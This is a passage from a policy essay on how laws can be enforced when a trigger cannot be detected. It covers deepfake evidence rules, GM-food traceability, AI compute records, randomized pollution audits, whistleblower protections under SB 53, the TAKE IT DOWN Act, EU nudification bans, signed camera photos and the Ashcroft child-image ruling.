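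The same problem arises in court when someone claims a recording is a deepfake. Under the ordinary rule in American federal courts, the party offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a jury to find it genuine, such as a witness who recognises the voice. The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules has considered an addition, Rule 901(c), which is not in force. Under the draft, the party alleging a deepfake would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding that AI had fabricated the recording. The other side would then have to show that the recording was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual.

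The first step requires more than a bare allegation. Without it, a defendant could question every genuine recording at no cost and make the other side pay for forensic experts each time. But a victim of a real deepfake may be unable to afford an expert to meet this requirement. If courts accepted a detector's result as enough, anyone could meet it by trying several detectors until one gave the desired answer.

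### Records that follow the product

For more than twenty years, the EU has required labels for a property that nobody can detect in the finished product. Refining soybean oil removes practically all its DNA, so a laboratory can't tell whether the oil came from genetically modified beans. Until 2004, food made from modified crops needed a label only if modified DNA or protein was still detectable in it. Two EU regulations from 2003 based the requirement on what the food was made from instead, so oil from modified soybeans now needs a label.

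Documents replace the test. A company that sells modified beans must tell the buyer in writing that they are modified. The mill that crushes them must pass this information on with the oil, and so must each later trader. They must all keep the records for five years, including records of who supplied and who bought each batch. Conventional ingredients may contain up to 0.9% modified material without a label if its presence is accidental or technically unavoidable.

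Two checks make it risky for a mill to falsely write "conventional" on its invoices. Whole beans still contain DNA, so an inspector can test them at the port or the mill gate and compare the result with the paperwork. The inspector can also compare quantities. Soybeans are about a fifth oil, so a mill that bought 1,000 tonnes of conventional beans and sold 300 tonnes of conventional oil has about 100 tonnes to explain. Inspectors can therefore establish the classification at one point in the supply chain and use the paperwork to trace it to points where they can't test for it.

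Gene editing removed the test at the start of the supply chain. An edit may change only a few letters of a plant's DNA, and the same change can arise naturally or through older breeding methods. A laboratory that knows where to look can find the change but can't show what caused it. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such plants fell under the rules for genetically modified organisms. Inspectors then had to enforce a category they couldn't test for in the oil, the bean or the seed, so they depended on documents from exporters, some in countries that don't require anyone to record the editing. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to treat plants with limited edits much like conventional ones, with a label on the seed but not on the food.

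AI rules that depend on records can be sorted the same way, by whether anything outside the records confirms them. A company's reported training compute is like the soybeans, because the cloud provider's bills separately record the chip-hours. So is an open-weight model inside a product, because an inspector with access to the product can compare the weights with the public copy. A declaration that no training text came from Claude is closer to the gene-edited seed, because even the developer may not know who or what wrote the text it collected.

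Record-keeping duties also create an offence that is easy to prove. An authority that can't prove what a company did may still be able to prove that the company failed to keep the log. This raises q most for careful violators, who would otherwise destroy the evidence. It also raises r, because disorganised companies with nothing to hide lose records too. A fine for missing records therefore deters best when honest companies would keep the records anyway. That is true of training logs, which engineers need to find faults in a run, but few writers need a record of which sentences a chatbot suggested.

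SB 53 does little to make developers declare or prove their classification. A developer that redacts a published safety document has to keep the full version for five years, but the law doesn't require anyone to keep the training logs that would show whether training a model took more than 10^26 operations.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An authority can require an outside auditor to check a company's declaration. New York City's Local Law 144 does this, but the employer hires and pays the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm or what evidence to collect. Most employers lease their tools, so neither they nor their auditors can normally see the vendor's training data.

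The best evidence on the effects of such arrangements comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors to visit three times a year, measure emissions and report to the regulator. The rules required audit teams to be recertified every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, and allowed the regulator to strike off anyone who filed inaccurate reports. But auditors often charged less than the measurements cost to take, which suggests that some never took them.

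Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. They picked half the plants at random and changed four things for them:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
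- A technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the agency's.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. According to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, when the true share was 59%, so the audits caught at most about one violator in eight.

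Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the plants responded by cutting their emissions by 28%, mostly at the dirtiest sites. In 2015 the state extended random assignment to all such audits, using software so that neither auditors nor officials choose who audits whom.

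The reform raised q in the deterrence condition, but there is little reason to expect that it raised r. The bonus rewarded accuracy, not violations found, so an auditor gained nothing by accusing a clean plant. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed, though they have other evidence that the second-year bonus helped on its own. A legislator who copied only the random assignment, because it is the cheapest part, might get much less than 80%.

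Parts of the package would suit AI rules well. An authority could assign someone to recalculate a company's training compute from its logs, pay them from a common fund and have a second team repeat a fifth of the work. Two competent people using the same logs and counting rules should get nearly the same total, just as two readings from the same chimney should roughly agree.

Capability tests are less suitable. OpenAI and the security company Irregular formed different impressions of GPT-5.3-Codex because they used different tests, without either being dishonest. If an auditor's pay depended on matching a second team, both teams would have reason to run only the same standard tests, and an unusual method that brought out a hidden ability would look like an error. It would be better to pay a team a bonus for demonstrating an ability the other had missed. Qualified people to assign are also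 scarce. Gujarat had many private audit firms, whereas Christoph describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to test the most advanced models as even thinner than the AI Office's own staff.

SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to publish how much outside evaluators were involved with each new model. It doesn't require an outside assessment, and a company can comply by choosing a friendly evaluator and naming it.

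### Employees who report the company

Employees may know what a company left out of the evidence it showed an auditor. They can report, for example, a second set of compute figures or a test result missing from the safety report.

The chance that at least one person speaks up grows with the number who know. If each of n people would report a violation with probability w, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is

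1 − (1 − w)^n.

If each person has a 5% chance of reporting a false classification (w), the chance that at least one does is 23% for five people and 64% for 20. These figures assume that people decide independently, which is too generous because colleagues have loyalties and stock options in common and often agree about whether the rule makes sense. Still, the formula shows why a company that wants to hide something keeps the group small, and why whistleblower laws try to raise w.

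SB 53 does this mainly by making retaliation harder. A developer may not punish covered employees for telling the authorities or a responsible manager that it has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and it may not use contracts to prevent them from doing so. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this but doesn't have to be right. In court, an employee who was dismissed, for example, must show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This rebuttable presumption fits well here because the company knows its own reasons and has the personnel files. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who used it monthly updates, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

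SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the computing cluster and knows that a model has passed 10^26 operations may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation, but only covered employees can use SB 53's reporting channel or get its protection for warning about dangers that break no rule. The amendments also removed contractors from coverage, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Outside contractors do some of the testing on which capability ratings depend.

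False reports are a smaller problem than false positives from a detector. A mistaken or resentful employee can cause an expensive investigation, but the authority can check the records before it punishes anyone. So q can rise a lot with little change in r. From January 2027 the Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about the reports he has reviewed, which should give the first indication of how often employees at these companies come forward.

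SB 53 lets a court award attorney's fees to an employee who wins a retaliation case, but it offers no reward for the report itself. American securities law gives whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money collected when sanctions exceed $1 million. At 30%, the reward from a single SB 53 penalty would be at most $300,000, which is less than many engineers at the leading AI companies earn in a year.

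## Rules that do not need the classification

Declarations, audits and whistleblowers help an authority find out whether an item meets a trigger. Lawmakers can also write the rule so that nobody has to find out. Such a rule usually either covers many people whose conduct was never the problem or replaces the hard question with another that somebody still has to answer.

### Intimate images, real or forged

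In *The Rabbit Hole*, Beck describes a woman in Ohio who began to receive nude pictures of herself by text message. Her mother received them too. The woman recognised some as photographs she had taken. Others, which she had never seen, showed her changing her clothes. Later ones, which the sender had made with AI, showed her having sex with various men. Sorting the pictures into real and fake would have done little for her, because both kinds harmed her.

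The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) does not require websites to determine whether an intimate image is genuine before removing it. Since 19 May 2026, a person who finds an intimate image of herself on a covered platform can demand its removal. The platform has 48 hours to take it down and to make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows of. The request must contain a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief statement that she believes in good faith that it is not consensual. She does not have to say whether it is genuine. The duty covers public websites and apps that mainly carry users' own content, as well as sites that publish such images as a business, but not email.

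A platform can use a checksum to find identical copies of a reported file, without any AI detector. But a cropped or re-saved version won't match, and the platform may have no duty to remove it until the victim finds it and complains again.

The Act's wording leaves some doubt about whether the removal duty covers forgeries. Its criminal provisions deal separately with "authentic" images and "digital forgeries", while the removal provisions mention only "intimate visual depictions". A court could infer that Congress left forgeries out on purpose, as the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains. A court could also conclude that the broader term includes forgeries, because the Act defines a digital forgery as a type of intimate visual depiction. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the removal duty, takes the second view and told platforms in its 19 May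 announcement that the duty covers images "real or fake".

That seems the better reading, since the Act's full title refers to "Technological Deepfakes". The narrower reading would bring back the classification in a cruel form, because a platform could keep an image online by arguing that it was fake, and the victim would have to show that it was real.

Prosecutors still have to classify an image as authentic or forged, because the offences have different elements. For an authentic image, the prosecutor must show that the person depicted could reasonably have expected privacy when somebody took or obtained it. For a forgery, the prosecutor must show that that person did not consent to its publication. Publishing either kind of image of an adult carries up to two years in prison. Threatening to publish one carries up to two years if the image is authentic and up to 18 months if it is forged.

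To count as a digital forgery under the Act, an image must also be "indistinguishable" from an authentic one to a reasonable person. The woman in Ohio noticed that the AI pictures looked glossy and mismatched and that the body was not hers. A defendant could argue that such a poor fake does not qualify. The man who sent the pictures pleaded guilty, so no court had to decide whether they did.

### The price of fast removal

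Here the uncertain fact is consent rather than origin. A platform cannot tell from a picture whether the person in it agreed to its publication, and it has two days to act. The Act deals with this by making a mistaken removal much cheaper than a mistaken refusal. A platform that ignores a valid request can pay up to $53,088 per violation, while one that removes a lawful image in good faith owes no damages if the circumstances made the image look unlawful.

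Suppose the FTC penalises one in 100 failures to remove, and a disputed post is worth $5 to the platform. Both figures are invented. Refusing a valid request then costs the platform an average of $531, so it does best to remove an image whenever the request has more than about a 1% chance of being valid. Even if it thought 98 of 100 similar requests were false, it would save money by granting them all.

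Somebody who wants to silence another user can exploit this. American copyright law lets a user contest a removal with a counter-notice, and a person who knowingly makes a false claim can owe damages. The Take It Down Act has neither safeguard, as The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) points out. The article suggests that Congress may have left out the counter-notice to spare victims further distress. That is a good reason, since the person contesting the removal may be the abuser, but it doesn't explain the lack of a penalty for deliberately false requests.

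The removal duty also lacks some limits in the criminal provisions, which don't cover images of adults who voluntarily exposed themselves in public or images that are a matter of public concern. Publishing a news photograph of a topless protester would therefore not be a crime, but the protester could later ask a platform to remove it. The EFF, a digital rights group, argued when the bill passed that the takedown provision could reach practically any sexual image and that platforms would rely on automated filters, which often flag lawful content. The Act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or grant, so outsiders can't easily work out how often lawful images are removed.

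### Enforcement in the first months

A missing removal form is one of the easiest breaches in this field to prove, because an official only has to visit the website. The FTC started with this kind of breach. In May 2026 it reminded 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of their duties. FTC staff then warned 12 companies that appeared to have no process for requesting removal. These 12 offer "nudify" tools, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a nude one.

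A missed 48-hour deadline is also fairly easy to prove if both sides have a record of when the request arrived. The FTC suggested that platforms give each request a number and let people track it. In *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (23 September 2026), it was still asking the public to report platforms that had missed the deadline. The FTC did not announce a fine in any of these notices.

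The Justice Department has had more visible results. The guilty plea in the Ohio case was the first conviction under the Act, according to an 8 April press release from the office of Rep. María Elvira Salazar, who sponsored it in the House. In May prosecutors announced charges against two more men. In June the government seized two domains that had published hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of famous women, the first such seizure under the Act, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey.

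These cases show that prosecutors can use the law, but they are poor tests of the classification in its criminal provisions. One of the seized domains was CFAKE.com. A harder case would involve a realistic picture of an unknown woman whose former partner insisted that it was genuine and that she had let him publish it.

### Deceptive content and nudification systems in the EU

The Digital Services Act's provision on realistic fakes also applies whatever tool made them. When Rijsbosch and colleagues turned it into criteria for their audit, they included computer-generated film effects, heavy Photoshop edits and footage from video games. They also considered this necessary in practice, because people are increasingly unable to tell these techniques apart by looking.

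This provision does not cover genuine footage of a burning tank captioned as coming from the wrong war, although it may mislead viewers as much as a fake would. The platform would have to deal with it under its broader duty to reduce risks to public debate.

From 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that make realistic sexual or nude images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, a provider breaks the ban if the system is intended to make such material, or if its design makes that result reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate technical measures to prevent it. A deployer breaks the ban only by using the system to make such material.

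The authority can enforce this without tracing any picture to its source. It can try to make the system undress photographs of volunteers, and one success proves that the system can do it. But a few successes in a thousand attempts would leave it arguable whether the result is "reproducible" and whether the safeguards are "adequate". These questions don't arise for an app that advertises undressing women, because its purpose is plain. They will matter most for general image generators such as xAI's Grok. The Commission opened an investigation into X over Grok under the Digital Services Act in January 2026, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

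A generator can't verify consent either. It receives the same kind of file whether the person pictured is a volunteer in the authority's test who has agreed or a stranger in a holiday photo who hasn't. A cautious provider will therefore refuse all such requests, including those from adults who want pictures of themselves.

Minnesota has also passed a ban on nudification technology, which xAI sued to block in July 2026. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, has no sympathy for such apps but thinks the law is too broad to be constitutional. The EU's test of foreseeability and safeguards makes its ban narrower, but it requires a judgement about each system.

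| Rule | What no longer matters | What somebody must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, removal duty | Whether the image is real or forged | Whether it is intimate, shows the person asking, and lacks that person's consent |
| Digital Services Act, realistic fakes | Which software made the content | Whether the content is fabricated and looks authentic |
| EU ban on nudification systems | Whether a particular picture came from AI | Whether the system is meant for this or lacks adequate safeguards |

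### Regulating companies by their accounts

Lawmakers could base rules for powerful models on a feature of the company, such as how much it spends on AI research and development, instead of a feature of the model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that this also suits the risks better, because many of them depend on how a company behaves. For example, a laboratory can guard its models badly, or use a dangerous one internally for months before any release.

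A company's accounts are also better evidence than its compute estimates. Auditors check them, and a company that falsifies them risks trouble with its investors, its lenders and the tax authorities. The incentives to misreport also conflict, since a company would like to report more income to impress investors but less to save tax. No outsider has a comparable interest in whether a training run took 0.9 or 1.1 × 10^25 operations.

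California's SB 53 imposes heavier duties on developers above its compute threshold if they and their affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. This revenue test reduces the burden on small companies, but it doesn't remove the need to count compute. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act instead covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models.

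Whether a test uses revenue or spending matters for young companies. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, reportedly raised $2 billion in April 2025 without having sold a product. A company like that could train a very capable model and have no revenue. A spending test would catch it, but would need a definition of AI research, because ordinary accounts don't separate that from other research. A car maker that develops driver assistance and a bank that builds fraud detection could both spend heavily on AI without training anything like a frontier model. An official would have to decide which of their engineers count, which is a new classification, though the official could examine payroll records to make it.

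Either test can miss a small company that cheaply copies a large one's achievements. Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to develop today, and that cost falls sixfold a year, Ho and colleagues' central estimate for training compute. After two years it would cost about $28 million. The true figure would be higher because salaries and data don't become cheaper that fast, but it could still be far below any threshold designed for the industry's leaders. A company trigger therefore works best on whoever develops a capability first, which gives the authorities some warning but little control over later developers.

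Companies can also restructure to stay below the revenue limit. A group with $600 million in revenue could divide itself into three firms with $200 million each, but SB 53 prevents this by adding up the revenue of companies under common control. The rule is less effective when two businesses cooperate without either controlling the other. If a laboratory licenses its model to an independent distributor for $300 million a year, and the distributor earns $2 billion from it, the laboratory is still below the limit. However, such arrangements are recorded in contracts, which tax authorities have long experience of reading.

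### Signing real photographs

Labelling laws require people to mark synthetic content, but people who want to deceive have a reason not to comply. Marking real photographs instead relies on people who want to be believed.

The camera attaches signed metadata, including the time and the camera model, when it takes the picture. It signs with a secret key stored in a protected chip, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for that key. An editing program that supports the same standard can add its own signed entry when somebody crops the picture. A newspaper can then verify the chain of signed entries back to the sensor. Leica sold the first camera with this built in, the M11-P, in 2023, and Google's Pixel 10 phones have signed their photos since 2025.

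Enforcing a legal duty to build cameras this way requires no detector, because an inspector can buy a camera and test it. Under a California law, from 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and recorders for sale in the state must offer users a hidden record of the device and the time, and switch it on by default.

A valid signature shows which device produced a file, but not that the scene was real. If someone photographs a screen that displays a fake, the camera's signature on that photograph is still valid. Sony tries to counter this by recording depth, since a screen is flat. The device can also have a flaw. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service after a photographer used the Z6III's multiple-exposure mode to get the camera to sign a picture it had not taken. Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued, so photographers who had made honest use of the feature also lost their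 proof.

A missing signature is almost worthless as evidence of fakery while most genuine photographs don't have one. Suppose 10% of the pictures on a platform are synthetic and none of these carries a camera's signature. If a share s of the genuine pictures has an intact signature, the chance that an unsigned picture is synthetic is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − s)).

| Genuine pictures with an intact signature | Chance that an unsigned picture is synthetic |
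|---|---|
| 5% | 10.5% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 95% | 69% |
| 99% | 92% |

At 5%, the viewer learns almost nothing. Getting to 95% would require replacing most of the world's phones and persuading platforms to stop stripping metadata from uploads. Even then, 31% of the unsigned pictures would be genuine. Many would come from people with old phones, or from witnesses to abuses who had turned signing off for fear that the device would be traced. A court or newspaper that treated unsigned pictures as suspect would doubt these people first.

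Signing also does little for text, because a writer has no equivalent of a sensor. A word processor could sign a record of the keystrokes, but someone retyping a chatbot's answer would also produce a valid record.

### A light duty for everyone

If nobody can tell which items meet a trigger, the law can apply a small duty to all of them. Let b be the base rate, v the benefit of applying the duty to an item that meets the trigger, and c the cost per item. The duty is worthwhile if

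b × v > c.

If a rule applies to every item but only 1% of items are relevant, the benefit for each relevant item has to be more than 100 times the burden of treating one item. The platform in the earlier example gets 10 million posts a day. If users had to spend three seconds per post answering whether AI had made it, they would spend about 8,300 hours a day on the question, 99% of that on posts that AI had not made. Dishonest users would still answer "no" for posts that AI had made.

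A rule that doesn't need the classification is much easier to justify when the harm is great and a machine can do the checking. A company that makes DNA to order can compare every sequence with those of known toxins and viruses without asking whether an AI model helped the customer. This screening addresses one of the dangers that motivate capability thresholds, without measuring any model's capability. The company still has to classify the sequence, and AI can make that harder. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign dangerous proteins and found that some screening software missed many of the new versions. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

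Another weakness of universal labels is that people stop noticing them. Researchers have studied this most closely with computer security warnings. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned people's brains over five days and found that the neural response to repeated warnings weakened. In a separate three-week experiment, people installing apps on their phones heeded the warnings less and less. Warnings that changed their appearance lost considerably less of their effect. An AI label is less urgent than a security warning and would appear far more often, so its effect would probably fade at least as quickly.

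Incorrect labels also influence people. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of the label "false". A law that put an AI label on everything would at first make people slightly more suspicious of accurate news, and later would probably have no effect.

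Firms may over-label on their own if a missing label is risky and an unnecessary one carries no penalty. Since January 2023, American food producers have had to declare sesame as an allergen, and keeping every trace of it out of a bakery is difficult. Some bakeries responded by adding a little sesame flour to bread that had never contained any and declaring it on the label. This made the classification certain but left people with sesame allergies with less bread to choose from. A cautious publisher could likewise run every article through a chatbot and put an AI label on all of them.

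### A ban on both, because nobody can tell them apart

Treating every item alike is harder to justify when the rule is a ban. The US Supreme Court considered such a ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Sexual images of real children were already illegal, mainly because making them requires abusing a child. In 1996 Congress extended the prohibition to any sexual image that "appears to be" of a minor, including images made entirely on a computer.

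The government argued in part that, as computer graphics improved, experts might be unable to tell whether a picture showed a real child. Every defendant could then claim that it didn't, and prosecutors could not prove otherwise beyond reasonable doubt. The government concluded that the law had to prohibit both pictures of real children and computer-generated ones.

The Court struck down the provision by six votes to three. It held that images made without abusing a child were protected speech unless they were obscene. Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that banning protected speech in order to ban unprotected speech "turns the First Amendment upside down." The provision could also have covered serious films in which adult actors play teenagers.

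The government replied that the law let some defendants avoid conviction by proving that the people in the images were adults. Kennedy answered that if the state had trouble establishing where an image came from, an innocent person who merely possessed it would have at least as much trouble.

Justice Thomas agreed with the result. The government had not named a single defendant who had escaped conviction by claiming that real images were computer-generated, so its fear was still speculative. But he thought a narrower ban with a proper defence might be lawful if technology ever made it impossible to prosecute people over real images. Image generators have brought us much closer to that point than we were in 2002.

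Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which combined several approaches:

- It replaced "appears to be" with "indistinguishable from" for computer images, and excluded drawings and cartoons.
- It let defendants, including those charged only with possession, escape conviction under that provision by proving that no real child was involved.
- It made it a crime to offer or request material as real child pornography, whatever the material actually is.
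- It banned obscene images of child sexual abuse even if the child does not exist.

The third of these best avoids the problem of origin. A seller who advertises a picture as showing a real child commits the offence by making the offer, so the prosecutor needs the advertisement rather than an analysis of the picture. The Supreme Court upheld this provision in *United States v. Williams* (2008). It doesn't cover people who say nothing about the images they have. The ban on obscene images also avoids the question of origin, because the First Amendment doesn't protect obscenity, but a jury then has to decide whether the image is obscene.

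*Ashcroft* limits bans on speech, so it would not stop Congress from requiring every large data centre to report its computing power. It does bear on the Take It Down Act, but the Act's criminal provisions look fairly safe, because a forged sexual image of an identifiable woman harms her even if no camera was involved, whereas the images in *Ashcroft* showed no real person. The Congressional Research Service reports that the highest courts of six states have upheld similar laws, and that most of those courts applied the strictest test for restrictions on speech.

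The removal duty is more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. Those state laws had no such duty, and it lacks the intent or harm requirements that helped them survive. A user whose lawful picture was removed could argue that Congress had again suppressed protected images because separating them from unlawful ones was too difficult. The government could answer that the Act requires platforms to remove only images published without consent, and that removing anything else is the platform's own choice. But platforms have only 48 hours to decide and are penalized only for failing to remove an image they should have, so they are under some pressure to remove lawful images too.
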